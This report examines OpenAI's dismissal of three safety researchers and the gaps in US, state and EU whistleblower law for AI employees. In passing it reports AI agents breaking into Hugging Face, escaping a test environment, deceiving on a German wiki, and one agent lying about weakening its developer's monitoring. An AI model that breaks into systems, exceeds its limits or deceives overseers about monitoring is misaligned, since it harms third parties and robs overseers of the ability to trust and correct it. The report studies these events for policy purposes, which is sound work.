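All three had been pressing OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable. Current models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and much of what anyone knows about the agents at Hugging Face comes from reading it. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship, writes out less of its reasoning. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* attributes this partly to recurrent depth, a design that passes information from a later layer of the network back to an earlier one, so the model computes more before it produces each piece of text. OpenAI's system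 card for Astra reports that its reasoning is substantially harder for people to monitor. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, replied that the computation behind each piece of text was at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4, but said he was worried about the trend too.

The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Over the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki. In August Balesni and some colleagues wrote a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also sent it to Greenblatt, without the company's secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt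 about it. Korbak was also in contact with Greenblatt, because METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the Hugging Face logs. They talked on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information published a story about the technique behind Astra, and within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

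The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says it told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. He replies that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that it suspected him of leaking intellectual property. Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department hadn't removed that access when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

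Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their side on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees and advisers. They deny being The Information's source and point out that the story undermined their own attempt to get rival companies to agree on limits. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They ask the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, and state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

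The next day, OpenAI's research leaders wrote in a statement, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They said the firings were not about raising safety concerns, that the company generally keeps employment matters private, and that they agreed with the letter on monitoring. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

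OpenAI also told the Journal it had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself. This is odd, because Wang says the email was the only reason she heard. OpenAI may object to something she did with the access, but it hasn't said so publicly, and she says she didn't share the contents with anyone.

The three researchers say they weren't whistleblowers, because they believe they had approval for everything they passed on. Twenty House Democrats nevertheless called them "apparent whistleblowers" in a letter to Altman on 29 October. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that was a firing offence. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. If the researchers are right, the case should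 worry many more people than would-be whistleblowers, because it also affects people whose job is to talk to outsiders.

### The case for confidentiality

Developers have secrets worth protecting, and some would be dangerous to disclose. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. A description of a company's unpatched security flaws helps attackers. Details of a new design let a competitor catch up without paying for the research, and if the design makes models harder to monitor, publicity may lead other developers to adopt it.

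Some insiders do steal secrets. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, with taking more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies in China. On 30 September 2026, the same week it fired the three researchers, OpenAI found a recording device in an executive conference room, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. According to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the FBI was called in and an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, on a charge of trying to intercept conversations. A bag in another room contained a similar device and the engineer's wallet. Prosecutors allege that he planned to place more devices around the office. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had taken weights, source code or customer data. The Chinese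 news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that he had pleaded not guilty.

Nothing links the engineer to the three researchers, and OpenAI had already begun examining phones when the device turned up. But the case makes the company's caution easier to understand, because someone carrying secrets out of a building and someone reporting a danger may both use private channels that leave no record, and a security team has to start asking questions before it knows which one it is dealing with.

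A rule against firing anyone who had raised a safety concern would be easy to abuse, since an employee who planned to steal from the company could raise a concern first to protect their job. Companies that welcome evaluators still withhold some information. When Anthropic announced in October that METR staff would get "employee-like access", it told its employees to share information with METR, except about model architectures, which it considered too likely to leak.

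The Astra dispute is difficult because the architectural feature that alarmed the researchers was also a valuable trade secret, so nobody could fully explain the danger to an outsider without describing the design. Balesni dealt with this by removing the sensitive details before sharing information. OpenAI could reasonably object that an employee with strong views on the subject shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as sensitive. But Balesni says he checked with his managers throughout, and according to the letter, internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation were still being written at the time. OpenAI calls the policies clear, and it could settle at least that part of the argument by publishing them.

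### Why outsiders cannot tell a pretext from a breach

Many commentators quickly decided that the reasons given for the dismissals were a pretext. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin calls the reasons weak and notes that they differed from person to person even though all three meetings took place at the same time. This difference is weaker evidence of a pretext than it looks, because one leak investigation can find different violations by three people, and a company that has decided to dismiss them all might well do so on the same afternoon.

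OpenAI's refusal to explain doesn't help much either. Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people in retaliation would have strong incentives not to admit it, so a denial is weak evidence. A company with good grounds might also say very little, to protect the employees' privacy, avoid a lawsuit or keep the leaked secret from spreading further. thezvi, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that there are legal, ethical and practical reasons for silence, and suggests that the Aschenbrenner case may have influenced this one. OpenAI had given a specific reason in that case and suffered for it, so it had cause to be vaguer this time.

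Nobody outside the company knows what information OpenAI says the three mishandled, or who talked to The Information. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but they also destroyed the evidence that might have cleared him. It would help to know whether other people OpenAI's investigators questioned had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, because that would make the rule look like an excuse.

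Another possibility, between the two stories, is that OpenAI found a real violation and judged it more harshly because the people involved were a nuisance. Balesni himself has entertained an innocent explanation, and The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing it were "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

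Critics fill the gap with OpenAI's past conduct. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that the company's word deserves little trust because it was slow to disclose what its agents had done. This is a fair reason to doubt OpenAI's candour, but it is not evidence of what the three employees did with the documents. A court could order the company to hand over the investigation's findings if the researchers have a legal claim.

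### How a dismissal silences colleagues

The staff who remain at OpenAI must also judge whether the company retaliated, and even a suspicion that it did can deter them from speaking up. Suppose an engineer with $2 million of unvested stock thinks there is a one in five chance that she would lose her job for raising a concern. She would bear nearly all of the expected $400,000 cost of speaking up, while most of the benefit would go to other people.

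Unclear rules make the problem worse. If OpenAI banned using Signal to contact outside researchers, an engineer would know to use email. But if she thinks colleagues lost their jobs for talking to evaluators "too much", she doesn't know how much is safe, and the cautious choice is to say nothing. This is why the letter's request for written procedures matters more than its appeal to the company's open culture, which OpenAI could endorse without committing to anything.

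It is hard to tell how many people have gone quiet. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. thezvi noticed that current employees had not commented on the firings, but they might be silent out of fear, out of discretion, or because they think the company was right.

A developer has a lot to lose if its employees stop raising concerns. The House Democrats' letter, citing The New York Times, described two OpenAI employees who warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI later found that monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, which suggests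 the two employees were right. After October, a colleague with the same worry might not speak up.

The researchers' worst fear about outside access has not come true. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR, on 16 November. But evaluators who work inside a company rely on staff to tell them where to look, and Wang has said she worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". The terms won't reassure them much, because Apollo Research, another of the four, can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The restriction guards against publishing rumours, but an employee who takes a risk to tell Apollo something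 can't be sure that it will ever become public.

### Blacklisting and the record of 30 earlier whistleblowers

Blacklisting, when other employers in an industry refuse to hire someone who has spoken out, is much harder to document than dismissal because companies don't have to explain why they reject applicants. No proven case at a frontier developer seems to be public. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected of leaking, but METR is a nonprofit evaluator, so this is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's competitors would hire him.

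The closest evidence is the career harm that Beri and Baker found in their 30 cases. They drew the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, Wikipedia's and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

Of the 30 whistleblowers, 57–67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37% of all cases) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). At least four received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57%, made little or no difference to 23–40%, and helped 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, who exposed the utility Pacific Gas and Electric, received $2.5 million from the settlement and became a clean-water activist. A damaged career is not proof of blacklisting, since someone may leave an industry because they are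 exhausted or no longer want to work in it.

Only four of the 30 whistleblowers (13%) are known to have sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified. Beri and Baker attribute the low figure mainly to their sample, since stories with anonymous sources are less famous, and partly to stress, which may have kept people from planning how to protect themselves. Some whistleblowers may also have gone public deliberately because they expected employers to hesitate to punish someone in the public eye.

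The bias towards famous, successful cases affects the other figures too, and it's hard to say in which direction. The lists leave out employees who lost their jobs and changed nothing, whose cases would raise the estimate of harm, and employees who quietly told a regulator and went back to work, whose cases would lower it. The sample is also small, at 30 cases, and nearly three-quarters of them happened in the United States.

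AI researchers also differ from the people in the sample. At least 77% of the insiders in the sample first reported while still employed, typically at an organisation with tens of thousands of staff, whereas Kokotajlo and Coxon spoke out publicly after resigning from much smaller companies. Beri and Baker expect the personal consequences to be especially severe in AI, because people may be giving up very lucrative careers and the industry is close-knit. But strong demand for AI skills should make it easier to find other work, at least for researchers willing to work outside frontier developers.

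## What the law protects and where it leaves gaps

Whether a frontier developer can lawfully punish an employee for reporting a danger depends on where she works, what her job is, whom she tells and whether anyone has broken a law. The United States has no general whistleblower statute for private companies. Congress has protected whistleblowers in particular industries and for particular kinds of wrongdoing, and states have added their own laws. Smulison, in *The Future of AI Regulation*, contrasts AI staff with workers in nuclear energy and aviation, who have clear statutory protection when they report a hazard.

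### Dangers that break no law

Most American whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. This works in heavily regulated industries, where a serious hazard usually breaks some rule. But in most states a developer can train a model that is very good at hacking, keep it secret and use it internally without breaking any law.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) apply this to the Hugging Face attack in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They consider a hypothetical OpenAI employee who saw beforehand that the model could escape its test environment and warned a government body. They conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected that employee, even though the warning would have been right.

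The main alternative is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even when the danger breaks no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act has used this test for decades, but it covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues stress that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. Teresa Chambers, chief of the US Park Police, lost her job in 2004 after telling The Washington Post that she had too few officers to keep the parks and roads around the capital safe. In 2011 the board that hears federal employees' appeals ruled that the act protected her and ordered her reinstatement.

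The word "specific" excludes general worries. Jacob Coxon's belief that AI could cause human extinction would probably not qualify by itself, but a test result showing that one model can defeat one safeguard probably would. "Substantial" is harder to apply to AI because researchers disagree widely about probabilities. Some consider a one-in-a-hundred chance of a mass-casualty attack substantial, while others consider it speculative.

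Employers can fairly object that under a danger test they can't know in advance which reports they must tolerate, and that an unhappy employee can call almost any product dangerous. But the AI laws and bills that use the test require a reasonable belief and protect reports to officials or superiors, not to competitors, so a mistaken report mainly wastes an official's time.

### California's two layers

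California has two overlapping protections, both in force. The older one, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers every employee in every industry. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose reveals a breach of a state or federal statute or of a local, state or federal rule. They can take it to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, a colleague with authority to investigate, or a public body holding an inquiry. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff, quotes a further clause that forbids retaliation against someone because the employer believes they have reported or may report, so a company that fired the wrong person as a suspected whistleblower would still be breaking the law.

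In California, an employee who wins a retaliation case can recover damages, and the employer also owes a civil penalty of $10,000, according to the law firm Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). Since 2020, successful plaintiffs have also been able to recover their legal fees. Under a change that took effect in 2024, courts presume that punishment within 90 days of the report is retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise (Rosenthal, *New California Law Makes It Easier for Employees to Establish Retaliation Claims*, 2023).

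In January 2026, SB 53 added a second layer of law for frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its rules are stricter for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Part of its effect on whistleblowing is indirect. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires incident reports. Breaching any of these duties now violates state law, so any California employee can report a breach under section 1102.5.

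The direct effect is that some employees can report a danger that breaks no law. The wording resembles the federal test, "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but SB 53 adds that the danger must result from a "catastrophic risk". The definition, which Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* reproduces, requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

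- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, argues that nobody can calculate the harm from a new AI risk precisely enough to know whether it meets this threshold. A threat to hundreds of people might not qualify if the deaths would occur in separate incidents, whereas New York protects reports of significant harm to even one person. SB 53 reduces the problem somewhat by requiring only reasonable cause, so an employee doesn't have to prove that more than 50 people would die. The exclusion of attacks directed by humans is more serious, because the obvious danger of a model that hacks well is that someone will tell it to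 hack.

The remedies under SB 53 are better than its definitions. According to the text of section 1107.1 on FindLaw, an employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Outsiders had difficulty judging OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026, and this rule helps with that problem because a company that gave vague reasons would probably lose in court. A judge can also order the developer to stop the punishment while the case continues, and can keep the order in place during an appeal. When deciding whether to issue the order, the judge must consider the chilling effect on colleagues.

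The state's fines are unlikely to deter anyone. A large developer risks a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, but only $10,000 for retaliating against the person who reported it. A private lawsuit is the more serious threat to the company, because an employee with millions of dollars of stock at stake could win far larger damages.

### Who is a covered employee

Only a "covered employee" can use SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic risk. The statute defines one as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", and courts have not yet settled how broadly this applies. Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights that causes loss of property, so a broad reading could cover everyone with security duties, as LawAI points out. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who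 work on catastrophic risk.

California's legislature narrowed the group of protected whistleblowers late in the process, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). There is a case for a narrow group, since people who assess risks for a living should produce better-informed reports. But the first person to notice a problem may have no formal responsibility for it, as OpenAI's trouble with its agents' message board showed.

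SB 53 also leaves out contractors, although frontier developers often hire them to attack and evaluate models before release. It doesn't protect outside evaluators, whether they report something themselves or help a government investigation. Spouses aren't protected either, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The law's definition of who is covered does not mention former employees.

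Covered employees still have to choose the recipient carefully. They can go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with power to investigate. LawAI doubts whether "federal authority" includes members of Congress. For dangers that break no law, the list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports, or evaluators such as METR. An employee who gives METR evidence of such a danger is therefore relying on the company's permission.

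A protected report may also result in no action. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken, and no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made a report every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause, a higher standard, to be protected from retaliation. The law also does not forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then fired her.

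### New York and Illinois

New York protects its workers better than California does, through a general law, Labor Law section 740, which has been in force in its current form since 2022. LawAI notes that the law covers contractors as well as employees, and reports of danger as well as lawbreaking. It protects disclosures to a superior or a public body, including a legislature, but workers usually have to try to tell their employer first. Remedies include reinstatement and back pay.

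New York's new AI statute, the RAISE Act, does much less for individuals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It will require frontier developers to publish their safety measures and to report incidents within 72 hours. Members of the public will also be able to report critical safety incidents and indicate whether they involved internal use of a model, according to IRMI, an insurance research company. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a worker cannot sue under it. An earlier version of the bill included protections for staff but did not use the word "whistleblower", according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

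On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James asked workers to report "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct by AI developers (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). Her office takes the complaints through a confidential portal. According to Mondaq, she said she could use the RAISE Act from January, the state's SHIELD Act on data security, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against hacking, and her office's general authority over illegal conduct.

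The alert invites reports of danger, but most of those powers require a violation of some law. The alert also creates no new protection against retaliation. A California engineer who reported a crime to James would probably be protected by section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency. A California risk assessor who told her about a lawful catastrophic risk might not be protected, because SB 53 refers to "the Attorney General", which presumably means California's.

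On 17 November New York Attorney General James created a unit to enforce the state's AI laws and give her other investigators technical help, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The law firm also says that New York's act and similar laws in California and Illinois amount to a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. Those duties fall on developers, so the state's general Whistleblower Act is more useful to an individual in Illinois. Since January 2025 it has protected employees who tell a government agency or a superior about a substantial and specific danger, as well as those who report lawbreaking.

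### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the act. Kodama and Chen explain that since August 2026 this has given enforceable protection to people whose contracts are governed by EU law. The directive covers employees, contractors, former staff, and relatives who might suffer because of the report. Whistleblowers can report inside the company or to an authority, including the European AI Office, which enforces the rules on the most powerful models and has an online reporting tool. If the employer punishes them afterwards, it must prove that the punishment had nothing to do with the report. Member states set the penalties, so the remedy depends on the country.

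The directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats a law's purpose. This leaves a smaller gap than American law does, because Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Ignoring a serious danger can therefore be a breach, and an employee who reports the danger is often also reporting a breach.

The act leaves a gap for hidden models because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an employee reports an unreleased model, the company may therefore have had no duty to breach. This exception directly affects reports about agents that misbehave during tests, and the European Commission has not tested it in a published decision.

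The EU's code of practice offers more protection on paper. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it, but Meta has not. Signatories promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information, acquired through work for the company, about systemic risks, if that person has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise applies even if no law was broken and the person has no European contract. But the companies made it to a regulator, so an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to enforce it in an American court.

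### When a developer must report itself

Whistleblower laws would matter less if developers had to report every serious problem. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

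In Europe, Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents, and the code sets the deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

If the developer has not resolved the incident, it must send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

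The agent incidents of 2026 show how narrow the American definition is. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counts if it causes death, injury or loss of property, but the agents did not access their own weights. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, and nothing suggests that it cost anywhere near $1 billion. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent can escape its developer's control entirely without triggering a report.

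The remaining kind, which comes closest, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents on the German wiki might fit, and so might the agent that lied about weakening OpenAI's monitoring, a case the company disclosed in October. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project was therefore probably right that the transparency laws did not cover these events, though the October case is arguable.

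The deadline also starts at discovery, so a developer that monitors its tests poorly, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack, discovers less and has less to report. In Europe, the Commission could not enforce these rules until August, after the attack.

An OpenAI employee who wanted to report the Hugging Face break-in would have had a reasonable claim to protection under section 1102.5, because breaking into someone else's computers can violate federal law. It is unsettled whether a company is liable when its agent breaks in without instructions, but the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. The German wiki is a harder case, because anybody could edit the site.

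### Contracts, trade secrets and the press

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic risks, or from making any report that section 1102.5 protects. It would therefore limit an exit agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. But it mostly would not restrict a promise not to criticise the company in public, because it protects only reports to officials and people inside the company.

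Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in force nationwide since 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The agency can fine a company for the wording of a contract even if the company never sues anybody. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the agency to investigate OpenAI, alleging that its agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before talking to federal regulators. The rule covers only possible violations of securities law, so it would help someone who knew that a developer had lied to investors about a model, but not someone who knew only that the model was dangerous. Dodd-Frank, the law behind the rule, also lets people who report to the agency claim double back pay if their employer retaliates.

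Trade secret law leaves a similar gap. Federal law gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report a suspected violation of law. Section 1102.5 makes an exception for employers who act against staff for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A company would very likely call an unreleased capability a trade secret.

None of the state protections described here covers a private employee who goes to a newspaper. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. The EU directive does protect people who go public if authorities have failed to act in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or achieve little. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's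 staff in London, also protects some disclosures to the press, but under stricter conditions than for reports to a regulator.

As a federal employee, Chambers could speak to a reporter without losing her legal protection because the law did not require her information to be kept secret. A private researcher who told a reporter about a dangerous model would have no comparable federal protection.

### Bills in Congress

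The US *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would fill many of these gaps. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The Senate version, as introduced, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general, any member of Congress, or a superior. Protected subjects include security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, violations of federal law involving AI, and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger".

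Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department took more than 180 days to decide. The remedies would be reinstatement, compensation and double back pay, and no contract could waive them or force the case into arbitration. The bill does not cover disclosures to the press, outside evaluators or the public.

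The phrase about a failure to respond fits hidden capabilities poorly. An employee who reports a dangerous model on the day she finds it may have no failure to point to, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond. It is also unclear whether a developer that secured the model well but told nobody has failed to respond. A court might read the phrase broadly, but a bill that protected reports of the danger itself would avoid the question.

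The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has had wide support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* records that 22 groups wrote to the chair of the Senate committee responsible for the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed a nearly identical amendment to the annual defence authorisation bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this is the whistleblower bill's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment adds contractors, but Grassley's original text already names them.

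In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips debate but fails if a single senator objects. The bill did not pass and was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A bill requiring developers to build an emergency shutdown also failed under this procedure in September. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected to it because Congress did not yet understand the technology well enough. On 17 November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain. Bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its new members take office in January, and their sponsors have to start again.

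The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would regulate AI developers directly. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would also have to report safety incidents to the government. Whistleblowers would benefit indirectly, because employees could report breaches of these new federal duties to an agency able to act on them.

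Passing the bill may mean giving up state laws. The bill came from a package that would override state rules on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

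Supporters of overriding state AI laws want one national set of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, a coalition of whistleblower groups urged Congress to reject the idea again in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025). The coalition wanted Grassley's bill to set a minimum standard in addition to state law, and argued that the bill could fulfil its potential only if there were meaningful AI laws whose violation insiders could report.

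The argument is strong for section 1102.5. If Congress cancelled SB 53's duties without replacing them, section 1102.5 would remain in force, but California employees would have fewer violations to report. If the FRONTIER Act replaced those duties with equivalent federal ones, employees would lose little, because section 1102.5 also protects reports of federal violations. They would still lose the right to report a lawful catastrophic risk if Congress also removed SB 53's own whistleblower section.

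### One concealed capability, three insiders

Suppose a company in San Francisco has trained a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help and could do billions of dollars of damage. The company uses the model internally and has told nobody outside. A risk assessor on the safety team measured this ability. An engineer who maintains the training computers saw the results. A contractor from a security firm used the model to attack practice networks. All three think the company is being reckless, and each is considering telling the government.

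If the secrecy breaks no law, only the risk assessor has clear protection in California, provided the report goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or the right person inside the company. The engineer would have to persuade a court that maintaining the computers makes her a covered employee. The contractor, who has seen the model at work most directly, has no protection unless a court treats him as an employee.

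If the company has told the Office of Emergency Services that none of its models has such an ability, it has made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 then protects the engineer as well, but only if she knows, or has good reason to believe, that the company made the statement. It may appear only in a summary that the company sent to the state, which the risk assessor is more likely to have seen. The contractor's position does not change.

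If all three worked in New York instead, the state's general law would protect them for reporting a substantial and specific danger. The table covers cases where the secrecy itself breaks no law and each person works where the relevant law applies.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Risk assessor | Engineer | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Protected | Unclear, probably not | Not protected |
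| California Labor Code 1102.5, in force | Only for a suspected violation | Only for a suspected violation | Not protected unless a court counts him as an employee |
| New York Labor Law 740, in force | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No right to sue | No right to sue | No right to sue |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act, in force | Protected | Protected | Usually not protected |
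| EU directive through Article 87, in force | Only for a suspected breach of EU law | Only for a suspected breach of EU law | Only for a suspected breach of EU law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17, in force | Free to contact the SEC about securities violations | Free to contact the SEC about securities violations | Free to contact the SEC about securities violations |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, pending | Protected if the company failed to respond properly to the danger | Same as the risk assessor | Same as the risk assessor |

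Unless the engineer suspects a violation, California law doesn't clearly protect her even if she only tells the risk assessor and lets him make the report. Kodama and Chen advise staff to see a lawyer before using an internal channel or going to the authorities, and add that many whistleblower lawyers offer free consultations.

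## How a reporting office can protect sources and check their claims

Suppose the risk assessor in San Francisco reports the concealed model to California's attorney general, whose staff write to the company a week later asking about it. Only five people saw the test results, so the company can work out from the inquiry alone that one of them has talked. Keeping the assessor's name secret would not help him much.

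### Why an office should sometimes investigate without a report

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models whistleblowing as a game with three players. An authority wants to stop misconduct, a manager may be committing it, and an employee can see what the manager does. The employee can send the authority a message but has no proof. The manager can't see the message but can see whether the authority intervenes, and can threaten in advance to punish the employee if it does.

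If the authority acts only on reports, the manager never has to carry out this threat of punishment. The employee keeps quiet, so no inspector comes. The authority hears no complaints and may conclude that nothing is wrong.

A reporting office can protect sources by sometimes investigating when nobody has complained. Inspectors will then sometimes arrive even though the employee said nothing. A manager who threatened to punish the employee if inspectors came must either punish a loyal employee, which also hurts the manager, or let the threat lapse, after which nobody will believe it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority that responds too closely to reports will stop receiving them.

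To illustrate with invented numbers how much cover this gives, suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance in any year that someone has reported it, and the authority opens an inquiry after 40% of reports. If the authority investigates only after reports, an inquiry proves that somebody talked. Now suppose it also investigates 10% of the companies it has heard nothing about. In 1,000 company-years, 50 would include a report, leading to 20 inquiries, and the other 950 would produce 95. Only 20 of the 115 inquiries, about 17%, would follow a report. If five people knew the secret and were equally likely to have talked, an inquiry would raise the company's suspicion of each to about 3.5%, instead of 20%.

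The table varies the rate of inquiries without a report and keeps the other two figures the same.

| Inquiry rate without a report | Inquiries per 1,000 company-years | Chance that an inquiry followed a report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 100% |
| 1% | about 30 | 68% |
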